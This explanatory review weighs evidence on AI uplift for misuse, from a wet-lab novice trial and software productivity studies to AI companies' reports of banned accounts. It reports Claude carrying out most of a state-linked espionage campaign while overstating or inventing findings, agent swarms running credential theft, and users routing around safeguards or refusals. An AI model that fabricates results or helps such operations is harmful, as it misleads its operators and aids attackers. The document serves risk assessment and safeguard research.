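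Heavier users were not clearly more successful. The researchers could check this only for cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the harder tasks. The odds ratio for heavier use was 1.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so the data are consistent with anything from some harm to a large benefit. The odds ratio for uploading more images was 0.95 (0.59 to 1.52). Even precise figures would be hard to interpret, because people who are stuck have more to ask. A student whose milk samples give sensible readings at the first attempt, for example, can stop asking the chatbot.

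Images matter because a novice may not know which details of a failed experiment to describe. The researchers found no image uploads from 40% of the AI group. The true share who uploaded none could be lower, because the researchers could not count uploads to Claude, which accounted for about a quarter of all AI use.

Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users came to think AI was helping them less, while people in the control arm increasingly believed it would have helped them. Harder tasks later in the study cannot easily explain this difference, because both groups faced them and reported similar effort and frustration. The researchers concluded that AI users had encountered the models' limits. People in the control arm had no such experience to lower their expectations.

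Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. In the AI group, YouTube got more votes than any single model, but votes for AI were split among several models, so the survey does not show that participants preferred YouTube to AI as a whole. That group also spent more time with AI than on any single website. Still, YouTube's ranking suggests that watching someone do a procedure taught participants something that written instructions did not.

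The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture. But for molecular cloning, participants needed a model to analyze DNA sequences and recommend materials, and the models often got these wrong. The researchers had expected the opposite when they used pilot simulations to decide how many people to recruit.

| Success rate | Expected with AI | Expected in control arm | Actual with AI | Actual in control arm |
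|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 58% | 53% | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 85.5% | 58.5% | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 63% | 42% | 18% | 12% |

AI was expected to add 27 points in cloning, which involves a lot of planning on a computer, and only 5 points in cell culture, which depends heavily on manual skill. In the trial, AI users had their largest lead in cell culture and none in cloning.

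### One choice made on a computer

Rodriguez and colleagues, of SecureBio and RAND, looked for the reason in one early step of the cloning task. Participants had to work out which of 17 listed pieces of DNA would join to make each of two target designs, and by what method. They could do this entirely on a computer, by comparing sequences. The researchers chose this step because everything later depended on it, a model with enough context should have been able to help, and the notebooks recorded what people did.

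Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as choosing correctly. Only 12 of those 56 succeeded, so the other 44 seemed to have known what to use but failed in the laboratory.

However, many of the 56 had requested other pieces as well as the right ones, and may well not have known which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore used the notebooks to record what each person used in their last attempt before they gave up or the study ended. Only 33 people had used the right pieces, and 29 of those had also used the right method.

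| How the AI group ended the cloning task | People | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 | 22% |
| Used the wrong pieces | 27 | 35% |
| Used the right pieces with the wrong method | 4 | 5% |
| Had a workable plan but did not succeed | 17 | 22% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 16% |

The success rate at the hands-on stage was 12 out of 56 (21%) under the original count and is 12 out of 29 (41%) under the new one.

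Rodriguez and colleagues say that the rate could be "as high as" 41%, because nobody knows how the 31 people with unworkable plans would have done with workable ones. People who chose the right pieces were probably more careful or more able than average, and those who succeeded at one task in this trial tended to succeed at others. If the other 31 would have succeeded half as often, the rate for all 60 would be about 31%. Because the 41% is based on only 29 people, chance alone also leaves a range of roughly 26% to 59%. The 41% could also be too low, because anyone who found the right plan late in the study had little time left to practice carrying it out.

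If all 60 had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed cloning instead of 12. The effect on the trial's main outcome would have been smaller. Only 14 AI users produced the virus, so perfect cloning could have raised the number who completed all three core tasks from 4 to at most 14, or 18% of the group, unless the time saved had also helped more people produce the virus. In the control arm, perfect cloning could have raised the number from 5 to at most 9, or 12%.

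The new count covers only the AI arm, so it cannot by itself explain why the trial found no uplift in cloning. People in the control arm faced the same choice, and at least the 14 who succeeded must have found a workable plan without AI. The trial's researchers had reported that AI users requested their first materials sooner than the control arm but requested correct materials at about the same rate. That comparison relies on requests, which did not reliably show what people used. A fair comparison would require the same recount of the control arm's notebooks.

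### Newer models and badly written prompts

Rodriguez and colleagues also compared the models from the trial with models from 2026 and found that the newer ones no longer made several of the consequential mistakes and handled badly written prompts much better. Turner (2026), in *November 2026 links*, quotes their conclusion that the older models gave less help than a current "text-based source could have".

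The result on weak prompts may matter more for novices than another gain on a benchmark. Experts write most benchmark questions, while a novice may ask how to join two pieces without mentioning that the choice of pieces was a guess. A test that uses only expert-written questions could miss large differences in how well models handle such prompts.

Giving an old prompt to a new model cannot show how a new conversation would have gone, because later prompts depend on earlier replies. Suppose the student with the flat readings asks whether to buy fresh dye, and an older model says yes. The next day the student asks which brand is best, because the first replacement did not work. A newer model that sees only the second question starts from the older model's mistake. Had it answered the first question, it might have asked about the instrument, and the student would not have asked about brands.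 Replaying old prompts can therefore make a new model look less useful than it would be in a real conversation.

The comparison can also make the model look more useful than it is, because a novice given a correct reply may still act incorrectly. They may misread the reply, or ask a second chatbot and follow its worse advice. If testers choose prompts because older models failed on them, newer models will tend to look better partly for that reason. The comparison is still good evidence that the advice has improved. Rodriguez and colleagues infer only that future studies "could find greater uplift", and confirming that would require new participants.

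### Skill, advice or the wrong questions

People who study these trials disagree about what held the novices back. Some blame a lack of tacit knowledge, some blame bad advice, and others think the novices did not know how to get good advice from the models. The answer affects how long the trial's results will remain useful. Better models would remove much of the problem if the advice was at fault, but less of it if the novices lacked manual skill.

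*Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the Los Alamos pilot, argues that the bottleneck in biology is often skill rather than knowledge. A novice may not know which tube or setting a protocol means, or what to do when the expected result does not appear. The Active Site trial offers some support, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable cloning plan still failed. Virus production was also hard, even though Active Site supplied the DNA and participants did not have to choose the pieces. Only 14 of the 53 AI users who had succeeded at cell culture produced enough virus to pass. Wrong advice may have contributed to these failures too, but nobody has published a similar recount for that task. Active Site suggests in its own summary that success was low in both groups because the tasks were difficult, time was short and the participants had no laboratory experience.

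The phrase "tacit knowledge" covers skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. They estimate that learning to recognize common failures takes weeks to months, adapting a protocol to local conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing undocumented failures takes years. They argue that people reassured by novices' inexperience confuse basic skills with advanced ones, and that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic ones.

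Some of their evidence is weak for this purpose. They point out that US institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields in 2022 and that thousands of students, some still in high school, enter an annual competition in engineering organisms. Most of those people presumably had teachers and working laboratories. The control arm's success at cell culture, without an instructor or AI, better supports their view of the basic skills. That group's results give less support to the idea that the rest comes easily, since fewer than one in five people in it succeeded at cloning or virus production.

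The best evidence that bad advice held people back is that 31 participants' last cloning plan could not have worked, nearly twice as many as the 17 who had a workable plan and did not succeed. But Rodriguez and colleagues deliberately picked a step at which a model's advice should matter, so the proportion may be quite different at other steps. The notebooks also record what people used but not why, and some participants may have misunderstood correct advice or relied on a website. SecureBio also had a position in this dispute, since Mak co-wrote both the reanalysis and the essay on tacit knowledge that appeared nine days earlier. This is a reason for someone else to repeat the count, though the count depends more on written records than on opinions about tacit knowledge.

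The trial's researchers suggest that poor elicitation also played a part, because four hours of training in using AI may not have been enough. This fits the written trials by Zhang and colleagues, in which models working alone usually did better than novices who used them. In cell culture, heavier use was not clearly linked to success, which suggests that sending more prompts was not enough but does not show whether better prompts would have helped.

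Bad advice and poor elicitation overlap. Suppose a vague prompt gets a wrong answer from a 2025 model and a right one from a 2026 model. A better model would have prevented the mistake, and so would a better prompt if the 2025 model answers correctly when an expert rewrites the question. Researchers could separate the two causes by giving older and newer models both the original prompts and expert rewrites. The finding that older models were less reliable on weak prompts implies that they did better on good ones, so at least some of their mistakes probably had both causes.

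For the cloning task, unworkable plans seem to have been the largest obstacle, and hands-on difficulty a substantial second one. Neither alone explains the whole trial. Which obstacle matters more also affects where protective effort should go. In another passage that Turner quotes, Rodriguez and colleagues write that if tacit knowledge really is insurmountable, the field should worry more about skilled insiders and about AI agents that misuse contract or remotely operated laboratories. Those routes would let an attacker get the work done without learning the skills.

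### Why weeks of failure did not fix the plan

The 31 people with unworkable plans could retry, report each result and switch models, but their last attempts still contained the mistake. In the earlier formula, this is a persistent error.

Participants probably knew that something had failed, but finding the cause was harder, because a failed reaction can look much the same whether the plan was wrong or the person made a slip at the bench. Novices have good reason to suspect their own technique, and a model that was not shown the original choice of pieces can suggest many improvements to technique without ever suggesting that the choice was wrong. Sequencing could identify an incorrect product, but only once a participant had a product to send. The formula does not distinguish noticing a failure from finding its cause, since it assumes that someone who notices a failure can make a useful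 new attempt.

AI users lost some confidence in the models over the eight weeks, but general doubt was not enough for them to identify which of several hundred answers to check. A novice could have become more skeptical of AI and still kept following a wrong recommendation from the first week.

The recount used only each person's last attempt, so it does not measure how often feedback corrected a plan. Some of the 29 people with workable plans may have started with the wrong pieces and then changed them. Comparing first and last attempts in both groups' notebooks would give the rate of correction. It would also show whether AI users kept bad plans longer than the control arm did, as expected if their trust in the AI was misplaced.

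Feedback may have worked better in cell culture, where the typical successful AI user needed three attempts. Part of the reason could be that dying cells are visible under a microscope and many of the common causes are well documented, so a novice can describe a specific problem to a model and get a short list of suggestions. If so, extended collaboration helps more when results clearly indicate their cause, and an extra month would add little if the failures were uninformative.

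A short test could also have caught the mistake in the cloning plan. A tester could have given each model the sequences and the two target designs, asked which pieces to use, and checked the answer without entering a laboratory. The same generation of models did very well on expert troubleshooting questions, which did not reveal this weakness. For this step, a better first answer could have helped many participants more than eight weeks of repeated attempts.

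## Long collaborations in legitimate science and software work

Novices in the Active Site trial faced bad advice, unfamiliar equipment and uninformative failures at once. Some studies of legitimate work separate these problems. In one, skilled scientists carried out a model's suggestions, so poor technique was much less of an obstacle. Others compared two models used by similar people, or tested people again after taking the AI away.

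### A model's suggestions in skilled hands

OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an attempt to improve a routine cloning method with GPT-5. Professional scientists did the bench work, unlike in the Active Site trial, where only 16% of the AI group succeeded at cloning. In each round, GPT-5 proposed 8 to 10 harmless variants of the step that joins pieces of DNA. The scientists ran the variants, counted the resulting bacterial colonies and gave the best results to the model for the next round. The prompts followed a fixed format, and people contributed no ideas.

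GPT-5 also worked on the step that gets the joined DNA into bacteria. It made all its suggestions for this step at once and never received any results.

| Step | How GPT-5 worked | Variants tested | Gain confirmed in repeat experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the DNA | Five rounds, with results returned after each | 44 | 2.6-fold |
| Getting the DNA into bacteria | One round, with no results returned | 13 | 36-fold |
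| Both improvements together | – | – | 79-fold |

The 79-fold figure means that the same amount of DNA produced 79 times as many correct clones. Most of this gain came from the step where the model received no feedback, so the weeks of feedback don't explain most of it. The comparison doesn't show that feedback was useless, though, because the two steps may have had very different room for improvement.

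The laboratory still mattered in the step where the model got no feedback from the tests, because the scientists could test all 13 suggestions and keep the best.

Where GPT-5 did get feedback, the first round may have supplied most of the benefit. The best variant from that round gave a 2.39-fold gain when people repeated it in a separate experiment, compared with 2.6-fold for the best variant from all five rounds. Noise was part of the reason later rounds added little. The scientists measured each variant only once during the search, so one lucky reading could send the next round in the wrong direction. When they retested the top eight variants, many did less well than before. OpenAI also thinks its fixed prompts kept the model looking for new ideas when it should have been refining good ones. A scientist free to steer the model or repeat a doubtful measurement might have gotten more out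 of the same five rounds.

No scientists worked on the same problem without AI, so the study cannot measure uplift. It also did not have GPT-5 propose 44 variants for the first step without seeing any results, a comparison that would have shown how much the feedback added. OpenAI chose a favorable problem, with a clear number to improve and results within one or two days. Novices whose cloning failed in the Active Site trial learned much less from each attempt.

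The method would suit an expert who has a working laboratory and a quick way to measure success. It would help a novice less, because day-to-day differences in the novice's technique could hide a 2.6-fold improvement. Most novices also need to get a procedure working before they can improve it. A robot that ran the best first-round variant achieved a similar relative gain, 2.13-fold, but produced only about a tenth as many colonies as people did. The model's advice still helped despite the robot's worse handling, but did not make up for it.

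The time experiments take limits how many ideas even skilled people can test. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) reports a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years toward later stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The survey used online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. But slow experiments would limit a lone attacker at least as much. If each experiment takes one or two days, six weeks allows about 20 to 40 rounds of feedback, however quickly the model replies.

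### Two models on the same task

Software returns results much faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people tried to shorten the running time of a script for fine-tuning (training an existing AI model further). METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and everyone had eight hours of active human time. People with Fable 5 matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

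Because everyone had the same task, the difference can't come from people giving harder work to the better model. A comparison like this could test whether short tests rank models correctly, although two models provide only one ranking. Everyone used AI, so the 1.8 does not measure uplift.

A large speed-up can also come from a small difference in results. Suppose the script takes an hour to run at first. People with the older model cut this to 22 minutes after four hours of work and 20 minutes after eight. If people with the newer model are always 2 minutes ahead, they need only four hours of work to get the script down to 20 minutes. That is a twofold speed-up, but the final scripts differ by only 2 minutes in run time. Large speed-ups are common wherever progress slows down toward the end.

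A speed-up matters most for misuse when someone is short of time, such as an attacker who expects a company to close their account. It matters less for a patient person who would succeed anyway. The result probably applies best to experts doing harmful software work, where running a program also quickly shows whether a change helped. In lab work, a better model could save time by preventing failed experiments, but it can't make cells grow faster.

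A much larger study found that losing Fable 5 made almost no difference to developers. On June 12, 2026, a US export control directive cut off every customer's access to the model for 19 days, and most of its users went back to Opus 4.8. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, compared the share of pull requests (proposed code changes) that were merged within a week for 297 Fable 5 users and 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised this share by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3), even though Fable 5 scores 10.8 points higher than Opus 4.8 on a leading coding benchmark.

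Hua found no improvement after five ordinary model upgrades either. The share of changes accepted fell by 0.9 percentage points (interval from a 1.9-point fall to a 0.2-point rise). In a slightly larger set of upgrades, developers who switched had 2.4% more changes accepted per week than those who didn't (interval from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more).

This measure had little room to rise, since projects were already accepting about 93% of the Fable 5 users' changes before the model came out. In a sample of 2,019 changes, developers had approved 95% of their own changes. Acceptance therefore mostly reflects whether a developer considered the work finished, and would miss many differences in quality. Hua also checked outcomes that had more room to change, such as acceptance within an hour, and found no difference.

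The two studies most likely differ because, as Hua suggests, developers usually hand over work that the older model could already do. METR's task had no such limit, because participants could keep looking for ways to make the script faster. An attacker trying something well beyond their ability is more like METR's participants, while one who needs help only with routine steps is more like Hua's developers and would lose little by using a weaker model. Strict safeguards on only the most capable models would do little to stop the second kind of attacker.

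### Experienced developers with older and newer tools

METR's two trials of software developers compared work done with and without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%.

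That mistaken belief may matter more for misuse research than the slowdown does. Experienced people doing familiar work could not tell whether AI was speeding them up or slowing them down. A novice has even less to compare against, so satisfaction in a survey or a grateful message in a chat record is weak evidence of uplift. People can also underestimate how much AI helps them. AI users in the Active Site trial came to think that AI was helping them less, but their belief doesn't show that its help had declined.

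The follow-up began in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, 10 of whom had been in the first trial.

| Developers | Estimated change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Follow-up, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

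Both follow-up intervals include zero effect, but METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than these estimates. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks that developers expected AI to help most. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may have made this worse. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to record how long each task took.

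METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, and that this kind of trial can no longer reliably measure the effect. The direction of the change is more certain than its size. The cause is harder to establish because the returning developers had both newer tools and, presumably, more practice with AI. New recruits also had the newer tools and showed a smaller gain. That could point to practice, but they worked on different projects, and the two groups' intervals overlap heavily.

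These trials also miss a possible benefit of extended collaboration. They randomized tasks instead of people, so each developer alternated between working with AI and without it. Anything a developer learned from AI on Monday would still help on Tuesday, when AI was forbidden. A gain that accumulated over weeks would therefore raise performance in both conditions and would not show up in the comparison.

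The early slowdown shows that AI can hinder experts on work they know well, at least when the models are weak. It is weak evidence about novices, who don't have five years of knowledge to rely on instead of a chatbot. It is also weak evidence of what an expert attacker could do with current models, which are several generations newer than those in the first trial.

### Learning a skill or leaning on the tool

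*Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports a trial at the Boston Consulting Group in which consultants worked as novices outside their own field. Some were given ChatGPT, which ran GPT-4 at the time, and 20 minutes of training in using it. The control group got similar training in public resources such as Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Each consultant then had 90 minutes for each of two data science tasks, chosen at random from three.

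Consultants using ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than the control group on coding, 20 higher on statistics and 17 higher on prediction, on a scale set by the average performance of professional data scientists. Those who already had some coding skill matched the professionals on coding and statistics. The researchers give the sample as 573 consultants, but 986 took part in some way and only 487 submitted work for the tasks. If dropouts differed between the two groups, the reported gains could be somewhat too large or too small.

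The researchers had designed the tasks so that ChatGPT could not solve them alone and a person would have to contribute at several points. An automated test on the same tasks would have recorded a failure, yet access to the model greatly improved people's work. An inability argument based on such a test would clearly have been wrong. The improvement required only 90 minutes and a person who could fill the gaps, rather than weeks of feedback. In the written trials by Zhang and colleagues, models alone usually beat the novices who used them, but those questions were mostly self-contained. The consultancy trial shows that a person using a model can beat the model alone, but it cannot show how often this happens, because the researchers picked tasks that would need a person.

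After the tasks, everyone answered technical questions without ChatGPT. The consultants who had used it did no better than the control group. They were also more overconfident about ChatGPT's abilities and worse at predicting which problems it could solve. Wiles and colleagues compare the tool to an exoskeleton, which makes people stronger only while they wear it.

Three hours is very little time to learn data science, so this is weak evidence about a collaboration lasting weeks. Physical work may also teach more than desk work. Someone who follows a chatbot's instructions for pipetting still has to do the pipetting, and gets the practice even if they don't understand the reasons behind it.

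An attacker with steady access to a model would not need to learn much, so dependence matters more when access ends. Closing a dependent user's account may take away most of what that person could do, provided they can't switch to another model, but it achieves less if the user has learned the skill. The overconfidence matters even while access continues, because it could lead to the misplaced trust discussed earlier.

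### Whether practice with AI pays off

People could also get better at using AI without learning more about the subject. In a study of one million conversations and automated requests from February 2026, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-term users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. The gap was about 3 points among people doing the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 points after also accounting for the model, country and type of use. Longer-term users went back and forth with Claude more and were less likely to hand over a whole task.

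A difference of 4 points is small for one conversation, but it could add up over a project. In the earlier five-step example, with three attempts per step and every failure noticed, if practice raises the success rate of each attempt from 50% to 54%, the chance of finishing rises from 51% to 60%. This assumes that the success rate of each attempt improves by as much as the conversations do, which nobody has shown for laboratory work.

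The 4 points may not come from practice at all. Early adopters may always have been better at using AI, and people who got poor results may have left before the six months were up. Anthropic acknowledges both possibilities. A study could address both by following the same people from their first week and including those who quit.

Records of software work are just as hard to interpret. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects accepted more of the code written by Claude, Copilot and Devin in the last quarter of its study period than in the first. The researchers attribute the increase to teams' growing experience with prompts and with checking the agents' work. But acceptance of code from two other agents, Codex and Cursor, was lowest in that same last quarter. Practice alone would not explain why acceptance rose for only some agents, and the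 agents were also changing.

In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) had Claude judge whether people's chats and requests sent by other software had succeeded. Success fell as tasks got longer, but much more slowly in chats. According to The Decoder, the success rate for software requests fell to 50% on tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours, while chats were estimated to reach that rate only at about 19 hours. The researchers attribute the difference to users correcting the model as they go.

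If they are right, a person's corrections let Claude handle tasks more than five times as long, and a test with a single request would greatly understate how much Claude can help. But people choose what to bring to a chat, and they can split up a long job or abandon one that is going badly. The software requests also involved a different mix of work. Claude judged success from the transcript, which may end before the user tries the advice. For example, a student could thank Claude for a convincing explanation of the flat readings, then find the next morning that the samples still all look the same.

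## Misuse observed on AI companies' own platforms

The people in the trials and workplace studies had legitimate aims. Several AI companies publish case studies of accounts they have banned, which help show whether real misuse resembles extended collaboration. Some does, but some takes about an hour, and some involves very little conversation.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) has the most useful cases. It covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases of biological research and six related to conventional weapons. Anthropic knew of no other private company that had published evidence of potential misuse of its platform for biological weapons.

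### Several weeks, a failed test and one hour

In one of the biology cases, a researcher studying a virus with pandemic potential exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about planning studies, analyzing data, interpreting results and choosing which experiments to do first. The project was at a very early stage, so it is unclear how often the researcher tried a suggestion and came back with the result. The use was sustained, but it may have included little of the feedback that defines extended collaboration.

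A group in northern Yemen came closer to the full pattern. Its members used Claude in place of software engineers on several weapons projects, with separate copies of the model writing code, reviewing it and doing research. They carried out a field test, which apparently failed, and within hours they asked Claude why. A troubleshooting benchmark with invented failures can't show what a group does with the answer or whether its next test goes better. Anthropic doesn't know this about the Yemen group either, and it has no evidence that the group fielded a working device.

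In a third case, a user obtained a complete grant application for research on dangerous viruses in a single session of about an hour. Claude Opus 5 supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design, the statistical plan and contingency plans. A one-session test could have measured this kind of help reasonably well, though neither the test nor the application could show whether the experiments would work.

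The thousands of messages in the first case did not necessarily provide more help than that one hour. The researcher could use only Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models, because safeguards on the stronger ones blocked this kind of work. Anthropic estimates that the researcher received "primarily clerical assistance in data analysis, study ideation and design". "Clerical" seems the wrong word for help with study design, which is a large part of a scientist's job. Still, Opus 5 is a much stronger model, and the choice of model may have mattered more than the length of the exchange.

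The first case also bears on Anthropic's decision to keep Sonnet 4 under lighter safeguards, which relied partly on a two-day trial. In this case, someone used the model for weeks and, by Anthropic's estimate, got limited help, as one would expect if the model were unable to give much. But the trial was about people planning to acquire a known weapon, and a trained researcher has less to learn from a weak model than a novice does. Anthropic's estimate may also depend on its tests. The company supports the estimate by noting that it fits what was already understood about the two models' capabilities, and much of that understanding comes from evaluations.

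Two other weapons cases show that long projects can involve little feedback from the physical world. One user took a suite of military software through 12 versions. Another had Claude play a hostile expert reviewer and revised a long technical proposal in response over many drafts. Claude's criticism may have improved the proposal, but it could not show how the equipment would behave. Despite the many rounds, this work resembles the written trials more than the laboratory ones.

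### Who the users were

The biology cases involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. The same research could help people develop vaccines or treatments. Anthropic says its published cases are not typical misuse, and it does not see the biology cases as evidence of an imminent threat. When it examined 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 distinct research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

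The people developing weapons also had relevant expertise and access to hardware before they used Claude. The September cases therefore provide a good deal of evidence about how skilled people use AI on long projects, which is one reason for trials to include experts. They provide very little evidence about a novice working alone.

Some evidence about less specialized users exists, but it consists mainly of questions they asked. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which reported that in the summer of 2025 hundreds of people asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons. This count doesn't show how many people tried anything or returned for help with a problem. Some were presumably curious or writing fiction,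 but a single worrying question might also be the start of a longer project.

### A person steering an automated campaign

Cyberattacks can last for days with little human involvement. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations and broke into a handful.

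Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, whether to use stolen credentials, and which data to take. In its shorter summary, Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one example, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and a person then reviewed the results for 2 to 10 minutes. In another, 2 to 6 hours of work were followed by 5 to 20 minutes of review. Human review therefore took at most about a seventh of the total time in either example.

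The percentages describe how people and Claude divided the labor, not how much uplift Claude provided. Choosing a target takes a few minutes but may matter more than hours of scanning, and a skilled state-sponsored group could have done much of the work without AI, though more slowly.

Although the campaign was long, it differed considerably from a novice consulting a chatbot between experiments. Claude retained the context of the operation across several days, so people could resume without reconstructing what had happened. Claude also got most results directly from its tools. This supports the earlier expectation that testing a model without a person leaves out less of a cyberattack than of laboratory work.

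A one-session agent task would still leave out the person who checks the model's work. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting credentials that did not work or presenting public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its claims carefully. A one-session task might count a false report as a failure, but a person running a real operation can discard the report and tell the model to continue. In the earlier formula, this person raises d, the chance of noticing a failure. It is fairly easy to notice that a password doesn't work, but much harder for a novice to work out why a reaction failed.

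### What sets higher-risk accounts apart

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They included only the banned accounts with enough detail to match the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase, but they also see a real change in behavior, with more people using AI inside networks they had already broken into. The score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack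 will succeed or cause serious damage.

Several traditional signs of a dangerous attacker turned out to be weak guides to this score.

| Characteristic of the account | Relationship to the risk score |
|---|---|
| Technical skill | Weak correlation (0.28), after removing skill from the score |
| Number of different methods used | Weak correlation (0.27) |
| Chat, coding tool or automated access | No statistically detectable difference |
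| Using AI to move through a network after breaking in | Average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts |

A correlation of 0.28 means that skill accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. Skill also made little difference to how many methods people used with AI. The least skilled users averaged about 16 methods and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026).

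Guru and colleagues conclude that orchestration now separates low-risk from high-risk attackers better than technical skill does. They use "orchestration" to mean building software around a model so that it can link the stages of an attack and carry them out with little human input. Their main example is the 2025 espionage campaign, which received the maximum score of 100 but used 30 methods. Dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many.

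The evidence that orchestration is a strong guide is weaker than the evidence that skill is a poor one. MITRE ATT&CK has no entries for orchestration, so the researchers could not count it across the 832 accounts as they counted other methods, and their conclusion relies heavily on one exceptional campaign. The score also includes the model's contribution, so someone who hands most of an attack to Claude tends to score highly for that reason alone. Because every account in the sample had already attracted attention for malicious activity, skill might be a better guide among users in general.

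If the conclusion is right, testers have more reason to worry about weak elicitation than about short conversations. A question about one stage of an attack would not show what a model can do when good software connects all the stages. A single-session agent task could show much of that ability if the testers' software is as good as the attackers'.

### Reports from OpenAI and Google

Google has described an attack that fits easily into one session. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that attackers compromised a cloud resource, then used AI agents to plan, build and run a large credential-theft campaign, all in less than six hours. SecurityBrief Asia dates the attack to the second quarter of 2026 and adds that attackers are testing groups of agents that handle operational errors with far less human involvement, so the agents can do much of the trial and error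 that would otherwise need a person. A six-hour test would be more realistic for an attack like this than a six-week one.

Anthropic's September cases include intrusions at a similar pace, one of which went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a continuing shift from basic prompting to autonomous groups of agents.

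A year earlier, OpenAI had reached a more modest conclusion in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), saying that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and do not gain new offensive abilities from its models. The company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. Its statement predates Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign and the much stronger models of 2026, so it is a poor guide to what attackers can do now. Even then, Russian-speaking attackers were using ChatGPT in separate sessions to make small, cumulative improvements to malicious software, according to Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors*.

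OpenAI's 2026 reports contain more about influence operations, which are covert attempts to sway public opinion. One of them, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a campaign against a Japanese politician. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user returned with a status report, clearly on the same campaign, and asked ChatGPT to polish the text. The campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT, and its main topics broadly followed the original draft.

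Influence operations post publicly, so OpenAI could look for their effects outside its own platform. It found videos with single-digit view counts and many posts with no responses. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) also reports little engagement with most of the posts it found from two other campaigns.

The outcome sometimes depended on factors other than the AI model. In a Russian-linked case from OpenAI's February report, ChatGPT produced seven posts from one prompt. One appeared on an account with more than 600,000 followers and received over 150,000 views. Another appeared on an account with 827 followers and received 57 views. Because both posts came from the same exchange, a transcript of it would not have shown which one would spread.

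### What platform records leave out

Platform records have no control group, so they don't show what the same people would have done without AI. Anthropic's definition of uplift in its cyber cases requires an estimate of this, because it counts the additional harm caused with AI, judged by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. The estimate may be reasonable when an attacker does in hours what used to take a team weeks, but it is much less reliable for a scientist who might have designed the same study alone.

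The case of the OpenAI user who carried on after a refusal can partly substitute for a comparison. The user evidently didn't need ChatGPT's help with the plan to launch the campaign, but described a wider program that relied partly on other AI models, so AI may still have helped. In a similar case, Anthropic blocked a request for help with a different grant application and banned the accounts involved. The people running the service behind the request regained access within days, and later editing requests suggested that the research had gone beyond a funding proposal. These cases show that a refusal doesn't necessarily stop a project, but they don't show how much it slows one down.

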